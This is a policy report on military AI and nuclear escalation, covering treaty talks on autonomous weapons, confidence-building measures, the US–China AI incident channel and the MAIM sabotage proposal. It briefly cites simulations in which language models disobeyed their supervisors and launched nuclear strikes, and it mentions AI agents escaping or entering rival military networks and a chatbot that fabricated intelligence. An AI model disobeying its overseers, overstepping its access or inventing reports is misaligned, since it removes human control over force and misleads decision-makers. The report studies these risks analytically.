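The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international expert panel initiated by the Netherlands, has proposed a binding agreement to keep nuclear decisions under human control. Such an agreement could bring in Israel and North Korea, replace seven different promises with one text and make it harder for a new leader to abandon the policy.

A legally binding ban on automated nuclear launch would still be hard to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme in breach of it. But Soviet leaders expected to gain from those weapons, while most leaders would lose power by automating nuclear launch, so states would have less reason to cheat than the Soviet Union did. They would have more reason to break limits on AI in warning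 and planning, where cheating might let them act faster.

If the agreement covered only the launch decision, it would mostly confirm what seven states have already promised. It would be more useful if it required independent warning and protected the range of options that leaders see. But nuclear-armed states have been unwilling to support even a broad non-binding text. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, attributes the limits of the UN resolution to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. All three would also hinder a treaty. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a narrow agreement that most nuclear powers could sign and a broader one that would do more to prevent a mistaken launch but that few of them would accept.

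## Would a treaty on autonomous weapons reduce catastrophic risk?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years. Roughly 100 of them now want binding rules, but the talks ended in November 2026 with a plan for two more years of drafting and no decision on whether the result will be a treaty. Binding rules could make unplanned clashes between armed forces less likely, but they would not address most of the ways AI could lead to nuclear war. Several nuclear powers also oppose such rules.

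### The two-part proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. In the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, it proposes two kinds of rule:

- **Prohibitions** on autonomous weapons that carry an unacceptable risk of breaking the laws of war. These include unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people directly.
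- **Restrictions** on all other autonomous weapons. The rules would limit what they can target, where and for how long they can operate, and the situations and scale in which armed forces may use them.

According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), a weapon counts as unpredictable if its operator cannot foresee the outcome of using force, because of either the weapon's design or what happens during use. A drone that keeps learning after launch might be an example. The ban on targeting people would cover a drone that searches for and attacks human shapes, while a drone that searches for tanks would fall under the restrictions, even though its attack could kill the crew. An air-defence battery could probably keep its automatic mode if it fired only at missiles and aircraft, within a set area and for a limited time.

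In *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*, Maurer (2021), then president of the ICRC, had already asked states to adopt both parts at the previous review conference.

### Supporters and opponents

The UN secretary-general, the pope and the Red Cross want strong, binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding text or are open to negotiating one. Jurist names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of this effort.

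The United States prefers voluntary guidelines. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the US position hardened over the six months before September and that the US formally asked at least six countries for support. Russia, India and Turkey also favour guidelines, and Israel opposes binding rules. The United States and Russia argue that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. Supporters of a treaty reply that governments did not write those laws with automated targeting in mind. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, whoever or whatever launches them, but it doesn't specify how long a weapon may search for targets on its own or how well its operator must understand it.

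China's position is between the two camps. In a 2022 working paper, it accepted the idea of banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly. Such a weapon would be lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately and keep evolving in ways people did not expect. Few commanders would want one, so the ban would restrict China little. European states' positions are closer to the ICRC's. Seven of them, including France and Germany, proposed their own two-part approach in 2022, although Britain has argued in the past that existing law is enough.

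In October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC counted 164 votes for a similar resolution in 2023, so support is broad but has not grown. Many more states backed the resolution than support binding rules, partly because voting for a non-binding resolution is easier than accepting a treaty.

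### The November 2026 conference

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans or limits weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In September its expert group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiations but complained that it left out some of the progress states had made (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

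The parties then met for a review conference from 16 to 21 November. Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the conference never formally adopted an agenda and did its work in informal meetings (quoted in Deen 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

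*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal then weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a pro-treaty group, but other accounts of the outcome agree on the main points.

- **Early in the week:** a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- **Thursday evening:** the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
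- **Friday afternoon:** a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law and add rules "where appropriate".
- **Saturday, about 2 a.m.:** the text proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer promised a treaty.
- **Saturday, 3:30 a.m.:** after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

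The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that the process should establish which weapons existing law forbids and which it allows states to regulate. Thöni called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The drafting may produce a useful text, but the consensus rule will still apply, so the United States or Russia could again prevent it from becoming law.

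### Which dangers a treaty would address

The campaign for a treaty is based mainly on the protection of civilians, the laws of war and human dignity. One of the ICRC's central ethical objections is that a machine should not make decisions about life and death. This objection would apply even if autonomous weapons never caused a larger war. Supporters therefore did not design the treaty to prevent nuclear escalation, which is the largest catastrophic danger.

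The table compares the two-part proposal with the six routes to nuclear war that Maas and colleagues describe.

| Route | Likely effect of the treaty |
|---|---|
| Automated launch decisions | Could prohibit them, but nuclear powers might demand an exemption |
| Less time to decide | Small, if limits on autonomous weapons slow down conventional fighting |
| Failures in systems around nuclear command | None, unless the system is an autonomous weapon |
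| False information | None |
| Cyber attacks on nuclear command | Probably none, because the talks focus on physical weapons |
| Finding submarines and mobile missiles | Could limit autonomous attacks on them, but not the search for them |

The proposal would not cover software that warns of an attack or recommends a target, as long as a person makes the final choice. The ban on weapons that target people would apply directly to mass attacks by small drones, though such attacks would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

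A treaty could still lower the risk of nuclear war by preventing clashes that might lead to it. Suppose two nuclear powers patrol the same strait with armed, uncrewed boats. A limit on where the boats operate could keep them apart. A limit on targets could stop them from firing at ships with crews, and a ban on unpredictable weapons would help each navy predict how its own boats will react to the other side's. In a speech republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the ICRC's president warned that losing human control over force "brings dangers of conflict escalation". The warning is plausible, but nobody has enough experience of such encounters to say how many clashes the rules would prevent.

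Binding rules might also slow the race to deploy. The UN and the ICRC said in August that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). A state that trusts its rivals to respect limits has less to lose by testing its own weapons for longer. Without that trust, a treaty would do little to slow deployment.

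If officers get used to the norm that people must control the use of force in conventional war, a plan to automate nuclear launch may also meet more resistance. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that each country has a selfish reason to want its enemies to keep humans in charge. A country that distrusts those humans may still think them less dangerous than a fully autonomous system that pursues military goals without compassion.

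All these benefits depend on which countries join. For illustration, suppose autonomous weapons account for a fifth of the nuclear risk that military AI adds, and the treaty would halve that fifth wherever it applied. The added risk would fall by 10% if every nuclear power joined, but by only 1% if the countries whose rivalries produce nine-tenths of that risk stayed out.

### The case for working on something else

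The best-known argument against concentrating on a ban comes from Christian Ruhl's 2022 report for Founders Pledge, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. Founders Pledge advises donors, so Ruhl asked where extra money would reduce risk most. The report finds that the largest organisations in the field work mainly on humanitarian problems. Few people study automation bias, faster decisions or nuclear stability, and those who do receive even less funding. The report also argues that a treaty, the most popular solution, is not the most tractable one.

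Founders Pledge therefore recommends that donors concentrate on strategic risks and on the states most likely to build and use these weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two countries. It prefers research and confidence-building measures to a legally binding ban.

The November conference supports this view of tractability, since Russia blocked the word "negotiate" after thirteen years of talks and despite a clear majority in favour. The table also supports the claim that a ban would leave much of the strategic danger unaddressed. However, the argument is about where to direct the next donation or researcher. It doesn't show that a treaty would be useless, or that supporters who mainly want to protect civilians should abandon it.

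The two approaches may also help each other. Years of talks have given diplomats shared definitions, which two rivals could use in a narrower agreement. But a treaty could create false confidence if politicians believed that banning "killer robots" had also dealt with the risks from nuclear warning systems and planning software.

### Checking limits on software

Inspectors have often relied on physical differences between weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried one nuclear warhead instead of three. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors could use a neutron detector to tell them apart with little disruption to military operations.

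No detector can measure a weapon's autonomy, because the hardware can look the same whatever the program does. An update can also change the program after inspectors leave. Both problems also apply to nuclear command software.

Access to the software would not be enough to prove compliance either. Many AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. Researchers are trying to translate these numbers into concepts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz conclude that the methods cannot yet provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Even a government that intends to comply may not know how its system will behave. In simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025), which Fujimoto and Benz cite, language models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

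Researchers have proposed ways round these problems. States could agree in advance which parts of a system inspectors may see, such as code, training data or logs, and use technical methods to protect the rest. Fujimoto and Benz propose using tamper-resistant equipment to track how much computing power participating countries use to develop military AI. They suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that computing power may be more closely related to danger in military AI than in AI generally. Tracking computing power looks more suitable for large planning systems than for drones. Russia's V2U drone, for example, runs on a small commercial computer with an Nvidia processor, according to Ukrainian intelligence.

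In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking how armed forces used their weapons instead of what the software could do. For each attack, a state would record the sensor data and the operator's decision. It would also calculate a short code, or digital fingerprint, from the record and deposit the code with an international body. The code reveals nothing about the attack, but any later change to the record would produce a different code. Inspectors investigating a suspicious attack could then demand the original record and use the code to check that nobody had altered it.

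Inspectors could check a random sample of attacks rather than every one. If a state makes 10,000 attacks and 1% of them break the rules, inspectors who examine 300 randomly chosen records have about a 95% chance of selecting at least one violation. But the state could leave illegal attacks out of its records, or fake an operator's approval before calculating the code. Inspectors would therefore need evidence from outside the records too, such as captured drones, whose software investigators can sometimes recover.

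Limits on where a weapon can go are much easier to check. Satellites and patrol aircraft can often detect whether armed, uncrewed boats have entered a forbidden zone, whatever software the boats use. Forbidding entry would also help keep rival forces apart. A modest restriction on location could do more to prevent nuclear war than an unverifiable ban on a type of software.

### Lessons from past arms control

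The ICRC points to blinding laser weapons, which states banned in 1995, before their use became widespread. That ban shows that governments can act early under the convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. But armed forces could give up blinding lasers easily because they had many other ways to disable soldiers. Autonomous guidance is harder to give up because it keeps drones useful despite jamming. Russia is already using such drones, so it is too late to ban them before anyone deploys them.

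Nuclear history offers a better guide to bargaining between rivals. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it for AI. According to research that Hatz discusses, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible later, once both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If the same holds for autonomous weapons, the major powers will accept binding limits only when they fear each other's weapons more than they value their own.

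Experts sometimes help governments see their interests differently. In the 1960s a network of American scientists and strategists argued that defences against nuclear missiles would drive the arms race. They persuaded officials in Washington and then Soviet experts, which helped to produce the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Maas drew on this history in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), arguing that expert communities can start arms control and that established norms can slow the spread of weapons. Maas was less hopeful about human control, expecting many military AI systems to suffer the "normal accidents" that Perrow described, so that a promise to keep a person in charge would not make them safe.

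Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take on the role physicists played in nuclear arms control. They recognise that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons, and that AI changes much faster than treaties do. An expert community would therefore need to include people who work at these companies, some of which sell to armed forces.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent. States have tried for decades to add inspections to it and failed. Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons: the work involves many private companies as well as governments, the ability to do it has spread around the world, and most of it also has peaceful uses. All three apply to AI, and software is harder to track than a laboratory.

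Some critics also doubt the value of arms control even when states comply. They argue that inspections can reveal weaknesses to an enemy, that limits can upset a balance of power that was keeping the peace, and that a treaty does not remove the conflict that made states arm. The first objection is especially strong for software, because knowing how a weapon recognises its targets can be enough to defeat it. The other two are reasons to design limits carefully, but they do not rule out a treaty, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several nuclear treaties while remaining enemies.

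Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Both treaties reduced the use of these weapons among their members, but some members left when they felt threatened. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

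Rauf expects the decision on a similar process for autonomous weapons to depend on the results of the drafting in 2027 and 2028. Negotiators outside the convention could write stronger rules, because no single state would have a veto. Those rules could protect civilians and make it harder for armed groups to buy small autonomous weapons, but they would not bind the nuclear powers that stayed away.

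## What can rival states do without a treaty?

While the treaty talks are deadlocked, rival states can still use confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and shared rules of conduct, which make accidental conflict less likely without limiting arsenals. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes them as a way to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. They suit governments that distrust each other, because a state gives up little by joining. For the same reason, they do little to restrain a government that wants a confrontation.

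### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other by flying low over ships and steering across each other's bows. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A captain who saw an aircraft diving towards the ship had very little time to judge whether it was attacking.

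The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two governments signed an agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It works as follows:

1. A navy that plans something dangerous to ships or aircraft, such as a missile firing, broadcasts a warning, usually three to five days ahead.
2. When ships meet, they follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and use agreed signals to show what they are about to do. A ship that is watching another keeps a safe distance.
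3. Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and pilots do not practise attacks on them.
4. If something goes wrong, the navies exchange information through the naval attachés at their embassies.
5. Once a year, officers from both sides meet to review the incidents.

The agreement did not limit the size of either navy. It had no inspectors and didn't need them, because a captain can see whether another ship is pointing its guns. Complaints went to naval officers, who had their own crews to protect and could settle a dispute in private.

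John Lehman, then US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations between the superpowers in the 1970s probably explain part of the decline. But the navies kept using the agreement in the early 1980s, when relations were very bad.

The agreement could not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The rules applied only to the high seas, so the two governments could not agree on whether the rules covered these collisions.

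China is more sceptical of such rules. In 2014 it joined the United States and other Pacific countries in adopting a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, but dangerous encounters have continued. American officials report that their Chinese counterparts compare these measures to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. On this view, rules that make American patrols near China safer also encourage more of them. The objection has some merit, but a collision could start a crisis whether or not the patrol should have been there.

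### Measures for AI and autonomous craft

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre applied this approach to military AI in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report for a Washington think tank. They proposed, among other measures, an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 accord.

Two rival navies might agree that an uncrewed boat will stay at least two kilometres from a crewed warship, give way if the warship approaches and never aim a weapon at it. The agreement has to specify the distance because software cannot interpret "keep a safe distance" as a captain can. Software could then follow the rules more reliably than a bored or angry crew. Each navy could also test its boats against the other's expected behaviour, which would make a rapid, unplanned clash less likely.

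Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous craft, for example with a special light or radio signal. A captain who got no answer from a marked boat would then know that it might have nobody on board. But many craft can switch between remote control and autonomy, so the signal would have to change with the mode, and a navy could fake it. Marking might also invite interference, since seizing an empty boat endangers no crew. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines, which the Pentagon said was clearly marked as American. China returned it five days later.

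Another proposal was to keep autonomous craft out of certain areas. This could prevent a state from mistaking a surveillance drone for the first wave of an attack on its nuclear forces. As with a treaty's limits on location, rivals could check compliance fairly easily. But a state would have to reveal where its forces are. It could safely name missile silos, warning radars and the approaches to a submarine base, since rivals already know where these are, but naming a submarine's patrol area would help an enemy find the submarine.

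A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan offers a partial precedent. The two states promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and exchange lists of them every January. A state already at war has less reason to accept such limits. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to strike Russian air bases and hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia had also been using those bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Ukraine would hardly have agreed not to attack them.

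States have a longer record of notifying each other of tests and exercises. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have promised each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. A similar notice for a drone-swarm exercise could give the place, the dates and the number of drones. Notifying rivals of software tests would be much harder, because developers may run thousands a week and nobody outside can see them. A sensible rule would therefore cover activity that a rival might detect and mistake for an attack.

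States could also exchange information about how they test AI. For example, they could compare the conditions that produce false alarms, such as the sunlit clouds that triggered the Soviet warning system in 1983, without sharing their software's code. Each would benefit if its rival's system made fewer mistakes. Armed forces would probably hold back the most useful examples, because an enemy could use them to deceive the system.

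Governments have mostly taken up the proposals that involve statements and meetings.

| Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Talks between officials and between experts | Under way, including between the United States and China |
| Human control of nuclear launch | The United States, Britain, France and China have made public commitments |
| Common practices for testing | General promises, and a planned US–China exchange |
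| Incidents agreement for autonomous craft | No agreement between the major powers |
| Marking of autonomous craft | No agreement between the major powers |
| Areas closed to autonomous craft | No agreement between the major powers |
| Ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | No agreement; Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed uncrewed torpedo |

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

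The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. States that endorse it promise to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and test systems throughout their working lives. They also promise to train staff to recognise automation bias and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

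The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspections. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but China, Russia and India had not. It may improve practice among American allies, but it does not apply between the rivals most likely to misread each other's weapons. The February draft called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The November text left this out, so the version most states endorsed does not address the most dangerous use of military AI.

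The United States first presented the declaration at a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started these summits, which bring together governments, companies and researchers. Support for the summits has not grown.

| Summit | States that backed the final document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
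| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 that attended | No | No |

The documents became more specific over the same period. The first was a short call to action, while the third listed 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. More detail gives a government more to object to, which may explain some of the lost support. The change of American administration in 2025 also matters, because the new administration is generally hostile to international rules on AI. Russia, which the hosts did not invite to the first summit, has endorsed none of the documents.

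The summits still let middle powers agree on good practice and write it into their own rules for buying weapons. But preventing an accidental clash between the United States and China requires measures that both countries accept.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular meetings followed.

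China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during economic talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. After President Xi's state visit to Washington that week, both governments announced the dialogue and the channel, and said the next exchange would take place in November.

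China's statement refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. If American officials began using the term only for the most advanced models, the two sides could disagree about whether a fault in an ordinary targeting program counts as an incident.

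The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This military channel may matter more for preventing war than the AI channel. If an autonomous boat fired on a ship, naval officers would need to speak within minutes, and a message between finance officials might arrive too late. The published statements contain no details on how the two channels would work together.

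#### A false report about a Chinese ship

A case from the war with Iran shows what such a channel might have to handle. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report based on four sources. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and found that it had no basis. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was not aware of the case.

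Huxiu suggests that this report led to the channel, pointing out that the New York talks began two days after CNN published it. The timing is weak evidence, because neither government has linked the report to the channel and two days is a short time to prepare a proposal.

The channel also probably would not have prevented the boarding. The Americans could not have reported an AI error that they had not yet noticed. They could have asked China about the cargo, but they might not have believed a denial, and asking would have warned the crew. The operation was stopped by a person who checked the evidence. The channel would have been more useful if troops had boarded the ship and found nothing, because a quick admission of the mistake might have kept China from treating the boarding as a deliberate provocation.

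#### What remains unsettled

In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would require a message or how the recipient should respond, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

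Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out similar gaps before the November exchange. It predicted that the two sides would discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. Huxiu identifies another dispute, over whether each country may decide for itself what counts as a serious threat to national security. China wants the obligations to be equal and doesn't want the United States to control the definition.

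On 10 November, Bessent said the American aims included preventing misunderstandings, comparing methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, as ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. In September, however, Trump had been reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

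Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent said they wanted humans involved in major military operations. Xinhua reported that they also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", although China uses that phrase for the whole relationship, including trade. None of these announcements explains how the incident channel would work.

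It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. As far as is publicly known, the incident channel has been promised but not built.

A workable channel would need a short list of events that trigger a message. These could include losing control of an armed system, discovering that one's own AI agent has entered the other country's military networks, and moving forces because of a warning that later proved false. Duty officers would need to be available day and night, with a standard form for messages and a deadline for acknowledging them. Governments would also need to learn about incidents quickly, since they can't pass on warnings that companies haven't given them. The Australian government heard about the OpenAI agent in its Medicare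 portal about three months late.

### Do hotlines help?

The best-known hotline was a response to the Cuban Missile Crisis. American officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important messages, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct link. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

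India and Pakistan have a military hotline. On 10 May 2025 their heads of military operations used it to arrange an end to four days of fighting.

In other cases a line existed and a government chose not to use it:

- In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. American officials spent hours trying to reach Chinese leaders who did not take their calls.
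- In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It did not immediately warn Pakistan over their hotline, and publicly admitted the accident two days later. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody.
- In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon and asked for a call between defence ministers. China refused, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

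The Indian case is the closest to an AI accident, because one side knew that a weapon had malfunctioned and the other did not. A duty to report malfunctions would have addressed this. China's refusals suggest a deeper problem, which is that American officials tend to think communication matters most in a crisis, while China has often cut it off to show displeasure. An agreement to answer the AI channel even when relations are bad would therefore be more useful than a new telephone line.

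The person who answers a call may also be unable to help. In February 2018, American officers in Syria called their Russian counterparts when a force that included Russian mercenaries advanced on an American position. The Russian officers said the force was not theirs, and American aircraft then attacked it, killing many fighters. An AI channel could fail in the same way if the person who answers does not control the system or will not admit to owning it.

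These cases don't establish how much hotlines reduce the risk of war. Leaders who use a hotline usually want to avoid war already, so some of these crises might have ended peacefully without one. But hotlines cost very little, so they would be worthwhile even if they prevented only a tiny fraction of wars.

A channel prevents a misunderstanding only if one side sends a message and the other receives it in time and believes it. Suppose the responsible country sends a prompt message in 60% of dangerous incidents, and the other side responds to 70% of those messages in time and believes half of those it responds to. The channel would then settle 21% of incidents. If routine contact raised the share of these messages it believes from 50% to 80%, the channel would settle about 34% of incidents.

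Since 1988, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres set up by the United States and the Soviet Union have exchanged routine messages, such as notices of missile launches. The centres are staffed around the clock, and the regular exchanges let staff know that the equipment works and what a normal message looks like. The US–China channel could similarly carry notices of exercises and minor faults, so that its first message would not arrive during a crisis.

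The hardest part is getting the rival to believe the message, because a government could use the channel to lie. It might attack a rival's network and then blame a runaway AI agent. In 1962 a Soviet official used a private channel to falsely assure the Kennedy administration that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive. A message about an AI accident will be more convincing if it comes with evidence, such as logs or instructions for disabling the agent, and if the sender visibly pulls back its own forces.

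### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A much more confrontational proposal, by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of reassurance. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that if one state came close to building AI far more capable than people, its rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage the project. They would fear that the state would use the AI to dominate them or would lose control of it.

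Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. A rival could begin by spying on the project, then quietly corrupt its training, disrupt the power or cooling of its data centres, and finally attack the buildings. A state that expected this response would have less to gain from racing. According to the paper, the situation already exists, and governments should make it more stable. They could clarify which actions would provoke sabotage, put data centres away from cities and allow enough transparency for rivals to see that a project is harmless.

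Sabotaging a rival's AI projects is attractive because it does not require trusting the rival's promises. States already have hacking units and missiles, and large data centres are difficult to hide. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, showing that covert sabotage of a guarded project is possible. But Iran replaced the machines and later expanded its programme. Sabotage may therefore delay a determined state without stopping it, so a rival might have to attack repeatedly.

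The main criticism, which Jason Ross Arnold made in a 2025 article for AI Frontiers, is that states cannot reliably tell when to act. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show whether it is running a chatbot or training a dangerous new system, and a breakthrough might come from better methods without any new buildings. A state could therefore act too late if it waited for clear evidence, or attack a harmless project if it acted on a suspicion. Spies could reduce this uncertainty, but a government that discovered them might move its work to a more secret site.

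The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on threats to strike first. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, so a state can avoid retaliation by not attacking. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack a project that has not yet harmed anyone, and has a reason to strike before the project moves somewhere harder to reach. If the target is in a nuclear-armed country, an overt attack could start the war the policy is supposed to prevent. Supporters can reply that some states will consider sabotage whatever the policy, so it is safer to discuss the limits in advance. That argument supports discussing limits more strongly than it supports relying on sabotage for stability.

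Covert sabotage would also undermine an incident channel, which works only if a government can convince its rival that a failure was an accident. Good sabotage is designed to look like an accident, so a country that had secretly corrupted its rival's AI would find it much harder to be believed when one of its own AI agents escaped by accident.

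## What can one state or one AI company do alone?

A government doesn't need a rival's agreement to test its own software, change how its nuclear forces respond to a warning or set conditions for the AI it buys. An AI company can refuse to sell for certain uses. Some measures would put anyone who adopts them alone at a disadvantage, which is the usual objection to acting alone. Others make a state's own forces more reliable, so the state would gain from them even if no rival followed.

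### Testing and review of military AI

AI can fail in ways that ordinary weapons tests miss. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon whose AI was trained on many kinds of landscape. If engineers then check and adjust it only in temperate Europe, it may get worse at recognising targets in the tropics, even though its training included tropical landscapes. Officers may not notice, because they cannot easily see how the model reaches its decisions.

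To reduce this danger, an armed force can test a system before deploying it, in the places and conditions where troops will use it and against people trying to fool it. It can then forbid use outside those conditions unless a senior officer accepts the risk. Testers should not answer to the office buying the system, because that office has an interest in a good result. Contracts can require suppliers to share test results and announce every change to a model. Once the system is in service, units can report failures and near misses to a shared database so that others do not repeat them.

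#### The US directive

The best-known national rules on autonomous weapons are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat. It requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it bans no type of weapon outright.

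Senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers.

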